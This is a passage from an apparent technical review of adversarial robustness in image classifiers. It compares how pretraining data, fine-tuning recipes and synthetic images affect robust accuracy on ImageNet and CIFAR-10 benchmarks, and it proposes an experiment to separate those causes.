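| 3 | CoAtNet-2 | labels, ImageNet-12K | 2,116 | 62.9% |
| 4 | ConvNeXt-B | captions, LAION-2B | 2,067 | 64.7% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-B | labels, ImageNet-22K then 1K | 2,001 | 56.7% |
| 6 | EVA-02-B | images alone, ImageNet-22K | 1,995 | 58.7% |
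| 7 | ConvNeXt-B | captions, LAION-Aesthetics | 1,992 | 60.8% |
| 8 | Swin-B | labels, ImageNet-22K then 1K | 1,990 | 60.2% |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-B | adversarial, ImageNet-1K | 1,974 | 55.4% |
| 10 | ConvNeXt-B | labels, ImageNet-1K | 1,938 | 54.7% |

The winning backbone finished about fourth on average across the 30 rankings. The best adversarially pretrained backbone came ninth, but it was only 27 points behind fifth, or less than one place per ranking.

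The top eight models were all pretrained on datasets much larger than ImageNet-1K, which suggests that more data helps. However, CoAtNet-2 (a hybrid), EVA-02-B and Swin-B were tested only with weights from the larger datasets, so their high rankings could be due to their architectures instead.

The ranking changed when fine-tuning was more limited. With 5 epochs of fine-tuning, adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 backbones took the top four places. With linear probing, which trains only a new final layer, adversarially pretrained backbones took the top eight, led by DeiT-S, a transformer about the size of ViT-S. Neither method can add much robustness to a backbone pretrained without adversarial training.

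However, none of these networks did well. The highest mean accuracy was 25.8% after 5 epochs and 30.4% with linear probing, both less than half the 66.0% from long fine-tuning. One reason is the batch size of 1,042 images. The flower dataset has only 1,020 training images, so each epoch updates the weights only once. An epoch on the largest dataset updates them about seven times. Five epochs therefore give between 5 and about 35 updates.

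Borda scores can mislead when most networks fail. In linear probing, an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 with a mean accuracy of 3.3% ranked ninth, ahead of a Swin-B with 26.7%. A network that gives nearly every image the same label keeps its tiny accuracy under attack, while a useful probe on ordinary features may drop to zero, so the weaker network can rank above it in most of the 18 rankings that involve attacks. Mean accuracy can instead favor networks that fail under attack, because an ordinary probe can reach 27% from clean and damaged images alone.

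### The same architecture with different pretraining data

The table gives results for four architectures after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Each architecture has versions with ordinary labelled pretraining on ImageNet-1K, on ImageNet-22K, and on ImageNet-22K followed by ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Pretraining data | Borda, TRADES | Borda, classic | Mean accuracy, TRADES | Mean accuracy, classic |
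|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 1K | 1,938 | 1,655 | 54.7% | 48.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 22K | 2,281 | 1,922 | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 22K then 1K | 2,001 | 1,799 | 56.7% | 50.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1K | 1,681 | 1,471 | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 22K | 1,650 | 1,394 | 50.2% | 43.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 22K then 1K | 1,773 | 922 | 55.0% | 29.9% |
| ViT-B | 1K | 1,267 | 1,086 | 41.7% | 37.7% |
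| ViT-B | 22K | 909 | 881 | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ViT-B | 22K then 1K | 825 | 840 | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| ViT-S | 1K | 671 | 433 | 30.5% | 9.1% |
| ViT-S | 22K | 823 | 666 | 27.5% | 21.6% |
| ViT-S | 22K then 1K | 775 | 659 | 29.0% | 20.3% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-22K instead of ImageNet-1K raised the Borda score in four of the eight comparisons (ConvNeXt-B and ViT-S, each with both losses) and lowered it in the other four (ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B, each with both losses). Changes in mean accuracy ranged from −11 to +12 points and averaged about 0.2.

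The scores of the weights trained on both datasets don't follow dataset size either. ImageNet-22K already contains the ImageNet-1K images, so further training on ImageNet-1K adds no new ones. But it lowered ConvNeXt-B's mean accuracy by 9 points with TRADES and raised ConvNeXt-T's by 5 points. Changing only the loss lowered the score of the same ConvNeXt-T weights from 55.0% to 29.9%.

Sampling error can't explain swings of that size. With about 1,000 test images for most datasets, the standard error of a difference in mean accuracy is about 1 point at most. The search for training settings is a more likely cause. Each combination got 140 minutes of search on one graphics processor, so the search could cover fewer settings for large networks, which take longer to run. A good or bad choice of learning rate could easily outweigh the effect of the pretraining data.

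Two versions of ConvNeXt-B trained on captioned images make a better-controlled pair. One was pretrained on LAION-2B and the other on LAION-Aesthetics, a filtered subset of it. The names of the released weights indicate that both models saw 13 billion samples, so the LAION-2B model saw fewer repeated images but didn't train for longer. Its mean accuracy was 3.9 points higher with TRADES and 3.0 points higher with classic adversarial training. The filter changed the content of the images as well as their number, and these differences are small compared with the variation in the table, but few comparisons of standard pretraining hold so much constant.

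### The comparison with robust weights

All five adversarially pretrained backbones were trained only on ImageNet-1K. Comparing the best of them with a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22K therefore changes both the kind of pretraining and the data. Comparing ordinary and adversarial pretraining on ImageNet-1K keeps the data the same. These are the mean accuracies after 50 epochs.

| Network | Ordinary, TRADES | Robust, TRADES | Ordinary, classic | Robust, classic |
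|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 55.4% | 48.0% | 45.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% | 49.0% | 47.3% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.9% | 37.7% | 25.8% |
| DeiT-S | 22.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 32.8% | 26.3% | 39.3% |

Robust weights were ahead in five comparisons and behind in five. For ConvNeXt-B with TRADES, robust and non-robust weights performed almost equally, so the top model's lead of about 11 points over the best robust backbone does not suggest that adversarial pretraining is harmful. That lead appeared with the ImageNet-22K weights, and a further round of training on ImageNet-1K removed most of it.

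The benchmark also reports that robust backbones did better when fine-tuning used a different loss from pretraining. All five of these backbones were pretrained with classic adversarial training, so the different loss was always TRADES, which was the better loss for most kinds of network anyway.

These results conflict with those of Hua and colleagues, who found that robust weights outperformed ordinary ones with every fine-tuning method. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways.

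| | Hua and colleagues | *A Guide to Robust Generalization* |
|---|---|---|
| Radius in fine-tuning | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Tests | clean images and l∞ attacks | clean images, damage, and l∞, l2 and l1 attacks |
| Networks | ViT-B and Swin-B | 19 architectures |
| Training images per dataset | 14,649 and about 50,000 | 1,020 to 6,922 |
| Length of full fine-tuning | 20 or 40 epochs | 5 or 50 epochs |
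| Search for settings | 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay | 140 minutes per combination |

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of networks. ConvNeXt and CoAtNet took the top five places in the benchmark, but Hua and colleagues tested neither. They found the larger advantage under full fine-tuning with Swin-B, and the benchmark has no robust Swin-B. Both studies found that robust weights are the better starting point in the restricted protocols.

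Both studies include ViT-B with ImageNet-1K weights, and their results for it do conflict. The benchmark's smaller radius is unlikely to explain the conflict, because it should have suited robust weights better. Hua and colleagues used robust weights trained at 4/255, so testing at 8/255 put those weights at a disadvantage. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned at 4/255, and with a fixed radius their robust ViT-B was far ahead of the ordinary one on FGVC-Aircraft.

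A more likely explanation is that the benchmark never trained its robust ViT-B properly. In linear probing, that backbone had a mean accuracy of only 5% to 6%, even on clean images. Hua and colleagues' linear probe on a robust ViT-B classified 79% of clean images correctly on Caltech256, which is similar to the benchmark's Caltech101. They also trained on larger datasets. The two groups used different releases of both the robust and the ordinary weights, which could also matter.

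The benchmark is therefore a useful guide to which backbones work within a limited search and a few hundred weight updates. It is weaker evidence about the best robustness each backbone could reach. Hua and colleagues' finding also needs qualifying because they list only one chosen setting per method and dataset, and they may not have run a separate search for the ordinary weights.

### Dataset size across off-the-shelf models

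Another way to look for an effect of dataset size is to test many released models without further training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It reports the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are changed, so lower is better. The rate is averaged over six groups of changes, including colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, new backgrounds, blur and noise, and artistic versions of the objects.

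A straight-line fit against the logarithm of the number of training images N gave

attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in data thus goes with a fall of 3.16 points. Over the full range, the fitted rate drops from about 36% to 23%. But the models with more data also tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two sizes. When Zimmerli and colleagues included the number of parameters P, they got

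attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀ N − 12.53 · log₁₀ P

At a fixed model size, increasing the pretraining data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the fitted rate by only 2 points. Most of the apparent benefit of data came from model size, or from something else that large models share.

The 0.46 coefficient is uncertain, and Zimmerli and colleagues give no margin of error for it. They converted the two variables into principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of them, and then converted the fit back. With both components included, this gives the same coefficients as an ordinary regression, so it is still hard to separate the effects of two variables that rise together.

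Some closely matched models suggest a larger effect. Two CLIP ViT-L models were trained on MetaCLIP datasets of different sizes, with images selected by the same method. The model trained on 2.5 billion images had an attack success rate of 24.3%, compared with 27.1% for the model trained on 400 million. For BEiTv2, another transformer, adding ImageNet-21K to a fine-tuning stage that otherwise used only ImageNet-1K lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%.

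How the images are selected also seems to matter. DINOv2-G, trained without labels on 142 million curated images, had the lowest rate, at 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close. Separate fits for web collections and other datasets showed nearly the same benefit from added data, but web-trained models were 6 to 7 points more vulnerable at equal dataset size.

Good results on blurred photographs and drawings don't imply any resistance to the attacks in the earlier sections, such as PGD. None of the study's image changes were made using gradients or a search for the worst perturbation, and many were plainly visible. Larger web collections may already contain drawings, which could partly explain why the fitted benefit of more data was much steeper for artistic images than for blur and noise.

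Zimmerli and colleagues use "adversarial fine-tuning" to mean training on images with geometric patterns added, rather than on attacks computed against the current network. They fine-tuned three ResNet-50s for three epochs with a pattern overlaid on half of the images. On a ten-class test with a dense pattern, one of them scored 87%, compared with 26% for the original. The improvement carried over to new shapes and opacities but poorly to new colours. All three models started from ordinary ImageNet weights, so the study doesn't compare pretraining datasets.

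*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) has the same limitation. Its three models, a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNet-V2, were all pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on clean images from four small datasets. The attack results also look unreliable. The ResNet-50 kept at least 23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at perturbation settings up to 0.5, although networks trained only on clean images normally fall to about zero at much smaller perturbations. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the paper reports identical figures for random noise and a one-step gradient attack.

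### Damage from ordinary fine-tuning

The off-the-shelf comparison leaves out what happens to a model's robustness when someone adapts it to a new task. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, measured this for changes in the kind of image, again without attacks. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, consists of eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches, cartoons, damaged photographs and objects in unusual positions. They fine-tuned a model on one variant with clean training, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant. If Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the accuracy on variant j after fine-tuning on variant i, the score for variant i is

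RIᵢ = (1/7) Σ [ Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ − A⁽ʲ⁾ before fine-tuning ], summed over the seven variants j ≠ i

The final score is the average over all eight choices of i. The table gives the results for ViT-B with 16 × 16 pixel patches. All versions had a final round of ordinary training on ImageNet-1K before the test. "Augmented" means that pretraining used stronger augmentation and regularisation.

| Pretraining data | Mean accuracy before | Change in points | Mean accuracy after |
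|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, augmented | 42.7% | +1.3 | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-21K | 50.1% | −0.1 | 50.0% |
| ImageNet-21K, augmented | 57.8% | −5.5 | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 60.6% | −38.0 | 22.6% |
| LAION-2B | 61.5% | −38.1 | 23.4% |

The models pretrained on the two largest datasets were the most robust before fine-tuning and the least robust after it. A series of CLIP models with larger patches, all trained on LAION images, showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion. The model pretrained on 100 million images finished with the highest accuracy, about 31%, and the one pretrained on two billion finished with about 16%.

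The collapse depends on the fine-tuning settings. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model's accuracy fell by only 4.8 points, compared with 38.1 in the main experiments. Hwang and colleagues add that the LAION-2B and OpenAI weights were still the least robust for ViT-B. This probably refers to the change in accuracy, because a loss of 4.8 points leaves the LAION-2B model at about 57%, and the ImageNet-1K model would have to gain 14 points to match it.

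The damage was worse with small fine-tuning datasets, and the LAION-2B model lost only 2 points with linear probing. The models trained only on labels did not collapse. The size of the pretraining dataset may therefore matter only in combination with caption-based training, but the supervised models were pretrained on at most about 14 million images, so their results don't cover larger datasets.

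This sensitivity to the recipe, though measured without attacks, resembles what Ngnawé and colleagues found when they adversarially fine-tuned CLIP weights. The architecture matters too. Among CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, ViT-B lost 37.4 points after clean fine-tuning and ConvNeXt-B lost 16.9. In the adversarial fine-tuning benchmark, where both networks were also pretrained on LAION-2B, ConvNeXt-B reached a mean accuracy of 64.7% with TRADES and ViT-B only 42.8%.

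## How much of leaderboard progress comes from pretraining scale

On ImageNet, the record for robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 rose from 59.6% to 71.0% when Wang and colleagues adversarially pretrained a network on 1.3 billion web images. Most of the gain came from steps that increased both dataset size and training length, so their separate contributions are unknown. On CIFAR-10, pretraining has played almost no part in recent records. Much of the leading networks' accuracy comes from adding tens of millions of computer-generated images to the robust training itself.

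### ImageNet before web-scale pretraining

Croce and colleagues keep a list of downloadable RobustBench models. Its leading ImageNet entries were the same in early 2026 as in October 2024. A Swin-L from *MIMIR* (2023) ranked first with 59.68%, and another Swin-L, from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), had 59.56%, a difference of six of the 5,000 test images. AdvXL isn't on this list, which omits some models on the full leaderboard.

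A ResNet-50 released in 2019 scores 29.2% on the same test, so the record had doubled before anyone used web-scale data. Wang and colleagues list ImageNet-1K as the only training dataset for the strongest 2023 models they compare, although some of these started from ordinary pretrained weights. So larger networks, newer architectures and better training recipes must account for most of that 30-point gain.

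The recipe can make a very large difference to robust accuracy. On the leaderboard, a Swin-B from Mo and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 38.3%, while the Swin-B from *A Comprehensive Study* has 56.2%, though their clean accuracies are only 1.5 points apart. This 17.9-point gap is larger than AdvXL's advance over the earlier record.

### From 59.6% to 71.0%

Wang and colleagues treated the Swin-L with 59.6% as the previous best. The table compares it with other large networks and gives compute in units of 10¹⁹ floating-point operations.

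| Network | Ordinary pretrained weights | Samples seen in adversarial training | Final image size | Compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | yes | 128 million | 224 pixels | 1.8 | 57.7% |
| The same network, tested on larger images | yes | 128 million | 320 pixels | 1.8 | 59.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | none listed | 384 million | 224 pixels | 5.3 | 58.5% |
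| Swin-L | none listed | 384 million | 224 pixels | 5.3 | 59.6% |
| ViT-H (AdvXL) | none listed | 5.16 billion | 336 pixels | 39.6 | 69.8% |
| ViT-g (AdvXL) | none listed | 5.16 billion | 336 pixels | 63.4 | 71.0% |

The record-setting ViT-g used about 12 times as much compute as Swin-L and scored 11.4 points higher. Going from ViT-H to ViT-g took 60% more compute and added only 1.2 of those points. The other 10.2 points separate Swin-L from ViT-H, which differ in architecture, dataset, number of samples, use of captions and image size.

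Wang and colleagues' scaling runs let us divide those 10.2 points further. The next table starts with Swin-L, then lists successive versions of ViT-H.

| Model | What changes | Compute | Accuracy under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ImageNet-1K | starting point | 5.3 | 59.6% (AutoAttack) | |
| ViT-H, ImageNet-1K | network and recipe | 5.7 | 54.9% (PGD-20) | −4.7 |
| ViT-H, ImageNet-21K | 10 times the images, 3 times the samples | 8.1 | 60.5% (PGD-20) | +5.6 |
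| ViT-H, DataComp-1B | 100 times the images, 6.5 times the samples, captions | 38.6 | 68.2% (PGD-20) | +7.7 |
| ViT-H, extra round at 336 pixels | larger images, 6.4 million more samples | 39.6 | 69.8% (AutoAttack) | +1.6 |
| ViT-g | larger network | 63.4 | 71.0% (AutoAttack) | +1.2 |

AdvXL's ViT-H was less robust than Swin-L when trained on the same dataset with about the same compute, so the new network and recipe can't explain the record by themselves. The two steps that enlarged the dataset added 13.3 points, which made up for the initial deficit and produced most of the lead.

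The table mixes two attacks, and accuracy is usually higher under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack. The initial drop is therefore probably larger than 4.7 points, and the gain from the extra round at 336 pixels is probably larger than 1.6 points by about the same amount. Both dataset steps compare PGD-20 accuracies, so mixing attacks doesn't affect them.

Pretraining ViT-H on DataComp-1B used 20 times as many samples as pretraining it on ImageNet-1K. Wang and colleagues held that number constant only in a comparison on ViT-L, where the difference was 1.4 points, so most of the 13.3 points could come from more images, longer training or the captions.

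More compute without more images doesn't seem to help much at this level. ConvNeXt-L used about three times as much compute as the version with a convolutional stem, but its accuracy was only 0.8 points higher. This fits the diminishing gains that Wang and colleagues saw from longer training on ImageNet-1K.

Wang and colleagues list 304 million parameters for ViT-H, which makes the final increase in network size, from ViT-H to ViT-g, look larger than it probably was. ViT-L usually has 304 million parameters, while ViT-H has about 630 million. The larger figure fits the compute figures better, since ViT-g has 1,013 million parameters and needed 1.6 times as much compute as ViT-H.

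### Image size and uncounted pretraining

ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem gained 1.7 points when tested on 320-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones, with no further training. This brought it within 0.2 points of Swin-L, with about a third of the compute. AdvXL's largest models finished training at 336 pixels, while Swin-L used 224 throughout. If Swin-L gained as much from larger test images as ConvNeXt-L did, AdvXL's lead would shrink from 11.4 points to 9.7.

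Image size matters even more under the other norms. The same increase in size raised ConvNeXt-L's accuracy from 47.0% to 56.2% under an l2 attack and from 22.2% to 33.8% under an l1 attack. These norms limit the total change to the image, so the attacker has to spread the same total over twice as many pixels in a 320-pixel image as in a 224-pixel one. Wang and colleagues compare AdvXL with the 320-pixel result when they report gains of 14.2 points under l2 and 12.9 under l1, which makes those comparisons fairer than the one for l∞.

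Wang and colleagues' compute totals also leave out pretraining, which they mark only for the networks with a convolutional stem. Singh and colleagues pretrained their smaller networks of this kind for 100 epochs on clean images. If they did the same for ConvNeXt-L, its true total would be about a quarter higher, because clean training takes one pass per image and adversarial training with three attack steps takes four. That would raise the total from 1.8 to about 2.3, still less than half of what Swin-L used.

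ConvNeXt-L may therefore have needed much less adversarial training because it started from ordinary pretrained weights. The evidence is weak because the two ConvNeXt-L networks come from different groups and only one has a convolutional stem. AdvXL similarly benefited from a text encoder that had already been trained, and Wang and colleagues list no compute for that training.

### Synthetic images on ImageNet

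*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a different source of images from AdvXL and reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, half a point above AdvXL's ViT-g. That lead is about 27 images if the test used the usual 5,000. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points for two separate samples, so the two models may be equally robust.

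Earlier attempts to use synthetic images on ImageNet had brought only limited improvements. Wu, Huang and colleagues increased both the amount of synthetic data and the size of the network. They also noticed that oscillations in the training loss led to overfitting, and they changed the training to reduce it. Their record, like AdvXL's, combines at least three changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of the added images alone.

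A record set with synthetic images is evidence that web-scale data is unnecessary only if the image generator wasn't itself trained on such data. A generator trained only on ImageNet-1K can help a classifier make better use of those 1.28 million photographs, but it adds no facts about the world beyond them. Many text-to-image generators are trained on far larger web collections. ImageNet-1K has about 1,300 photographs of each class, and a web-trained generator may have learned to draw a particular bird from many more. A classifier trained on the generator's images would then benefit from those outside photographs without training on them directly.

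A fair comparison with AdvXL would therefore count the images and compute that went into the generator. Researchers could measure the indirect benefit by training two generators of the same design, one on ImageNet-1K and one on a web collection, and using equal numbers of their images in otherwise identical robust training runs. Any gain in the classifier's robustness from using the web-trained generator would show how much the additional data had helped.

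Synthetic images don't make a classifier robust without adversarial training. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need* (2024) compares models trained on real images with "synthetic clones" trained on generated ones. The clones, especially those trained with labels, were significantly more vulnerable to adversarial examples. This doesn't conflict with the results of Wu, Huang and colleagues, because they used synthetic images in adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also had no robustness after ordinary training on additional real photographs.

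### Generated images on CIFAR-10

The effect of generated images is easier to trace on CIFAR-10, because several groups used the same network, a WRN-70-16, which is a deeper and wider version of the WRN-28-10. The results in the next table come from four papers:

- *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), for the first two rows
- *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), for the next two
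- *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), for the network with 100 million generated images
- *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), for the last row

The generated image counts come from *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces the RobustBench leaderboard of early 2024. All robust accuracies are for ε = 8/255.

| Year | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
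|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |

By 2021, training on 100 million generated images gave about the same robust accuracy as training on real outside images, but clean accuracy was still 2 to 3 points lower. The 2023 network did better than all earlier ones on both measures.

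The quality of the generated images appears to matter more than their number. Increasing the number from 1 million to 100 million raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points on WRN-70-16, 2.7 on the smaller WRN-28-10 and 1.8 on ResNet-18, or roughly one point per tenfold increase. *Better Diffusion Models* then gained another 4.6 points on WRN-70-16 with 50 million images and 3.9 points on WRN-28-10 with 20 million.

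Both sets of images came from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and then create new ones from pure noise. The 2023 images came from a newer version that produces more realistic pictures. Part of the later gain could also come from the training recipe, which used label smoothing (slightly less confident target labels) and thousands of epochs.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied these influences together in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from model size, dataset size and synthetic image quality. The laws pointed to inefficiencies in earlier methods. The RobustBench list supports this, since their WRN-82-8 reached 71.6%, about a point more than WRN-70-16, with less than a third as many weights. Their largest network, a WRN-94-16, leads the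 list with 73.7%.

### What the generated images contribute

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied only the share of generated images in training. They trained a ViT-B with 2 × 2 pixel patches on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs per run, using the TRADES loss and the 50 million images from *Better Diffusion Models*. The table gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack.

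| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 17 points when the share of generated images increased from zero to 90%. That gain probably overstates the benefit of generated images over well-run training on CIFAR-10 alone. Wu, Song and colleagues always kept the weights from the last epoch, and training for a thousand epochs on 50,000 images probably caused severe overfitting of the kind Rice and colleagues described.

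The network trained only on generated images did almost as well as the one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images. The real photographs seem to have added little once the generator had learned from them. This makes sense if the generated images help mainly by preventing memorisation, since a network can't memorise millions of slightly different pictures as easily as 50,000 repeated ones.

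The generated images also approximate the additional samples in Schmidt and colleagues' theory, which assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 learns that distribution imperfectly, so beyond some point further images would repeat its mistakes, and improving the generator would help more than adding images. The improvement in 2023 fits this explanation.

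Training longer on the same 50 million images then raised ViT-L's accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.2% after 2,000 epochs to 75.0% after 10,000. Replacing ViT-B with ViT-L had added only 0.9 points at 2,000 epochs. The 75.0% result is 1.3 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.7%, a lead about twice the standard error of the difference for two separate samples of 10,000 images. Wu, Song and colleagues report a lead of 3.9 points over the previous best because they compare their result with a network that scored 71.1%.

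### What counts as extra data

*Initial Query* shows that RobustBench lists networks trained with up to 100 million generated images as using no extra data. This classification makes sense if the generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, because no outside photographs then influence the classifier, even indirectly. It would be misleading if the generator had trained on a larger collection. Removing every entry listed as using extra data still leaves networks trained on 2,000 times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains.

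Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, investigate whether the generated training images behind these entries resemble the test images so closely that they inflate the scores. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 learns from photographs that share a source with the test set. When it produces 50 million pictures, some may resemble particular test images more closely than any original training image does. Any resulting gains in score would hold on the benchmark but be smaller on photographs from other sources, and a new test set from one of those sources could measure the difference.

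Pretraining on other datasets counts as extra data. The network that Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially pretrained on ImageNet scores 54.9% and stood 58th on the later list. An XCiT-L12 from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, which apparently also drew its extra data from ImageNet, scores 57.6% and stood 43rd. Both are far below the leaders, but both are older, and the Hendrycks network is much smaller. Their positions therefore don't rule out that pretraining would help a modern network that also trains on generated images.

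### Robust networks combined with ordinary ones

Two of the higher CIFAR-10 entries use ordinary pretraining in another way. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) and *MixedNUTS* (2024) each combine the outputs of a robust WRN-70-16 with those of a ResNet-152. According to *Initial Query*, the robust network in each pair used only generated images, but RobustBench marks both entries as using extra data. That data must have been used to train the ResNet-152, which supplies the ordinary accuracy.

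The robust half appears to be the network from *Better Diffusion Models*, so its own scores give a baseline.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust WRN-70-16 alone | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| *MixedNUTS* | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| *Adaptive Smoothing* | 95.2% | 68.1% |

Each combination gained about 2 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.0 to 2.6 points of robust accuracy. *MixedNUTS* shows the same pattern on ImageNet, where it combines a ConvNeXtV2-L with a Swin-L. It has 81.5% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the leading Swin-L from *A Comprehensive Study*.

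An attacker can fool the ordinary network with very small changes, so under attack the combination has to rely on the robust one. Pretraining the ordinary network on more data can improve accuracy on clean images, but would not obviously improve accuracy under attack. These entries therefore benefit from large-scale ordinary pretraining but are slightly less robust than the robust network they started with.

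### An experiment that would separate the causes

Comparing leaderboard entries cannot isolate the effect of pretraining data, because developers chose each entry's architecture, data and recipe together. Comparisons of released models have the same problem. In the one by Zimmerli and colleagues, for example, larger datasets tended to go with larger networks. Separating the causes requires an experiment that tests each type of pretraining at each dataset size.

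An experimenter could draw random sets of 1.3 million, 13 million and 130 million captioned images from DataComp-1B, each contained in the next. The content, filtering and caption style would then stay the same as the number of images grew. For each set, the experimenter would pretrain one network on clean images and another on perturbed images, then adversarially fine-tune every network on ImageNet-1K in the same way.

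Adversarial pretraining with a one-step attack takes about twice as much compute per image as clean pretraining. With equal compute, if the adversarial runs process 256 million samples, as AdvXL's shorter runs did, the clean runs can process 512 million. The adversarial runs would make about 200, 20 and 2 passes through the three sets, and the clean runs would make twice as many. Comparisons between set sizes within each type of pretraining would still use the same number of samples.

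Some further conditions would make the result easier to interpret:

- Repeat each setting with three random seeds, to measure the variation from retraining.
- Add networks that skip pretraining and spend the same total compute on robust training alone.
- Repeat the fine-tuning with a gradually increasing radius, since Ngnawé and colleagues found that this could reverse a comparison between starting weights.
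- Repeat the fine-tuning on a small dataset, where the pretraining images have more room to help.

The main result would be the gain from more images in adversarial pretraining minus the same gain in standard pretraining. This calculation uses four accuracies, so its sampling error is larger than when comparing two. With accuracies near 50%, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points on 5,000 test images and about 0.45 points on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

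The smaller error is necessary because the expected effect is small. When moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K, Wang and colleagues gained 1.4 points with adversarial pretraining, while Singh and colleagues' three comparisons with standard pretraining showed an average loss of 0.2 points. This 1.6-point difference would be hard to detect with 5,000 test images and fairly clear with 50,000.

The main experiment would need a modest amount of compute by the standards of recent records. It needs 18 runs to cover every combination of two types of pretraining, three dataset sizes and three seeds. AdvXL's ViT-B run on ImageNet-1K used 0.5 units of compute, including fine-tuning, so 18 such runs would use about 9 units, or 14% of what the record-setting ViT-g used. With ViT-L, the total would be about 31 units, just under half of what ViT-g used.

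If robust accuracy rose with dataset size only after adversarial pretraining, the added images would help because training perturbs them. Similar gains after both adversarial and standard pretraining would suggest that the gains come from broader visual knowledge. If more images helped neither type when the number of samples seen in training was fixed, AdvXL's large gains would more likely come from its longer training schedule or its change from labels to captions.
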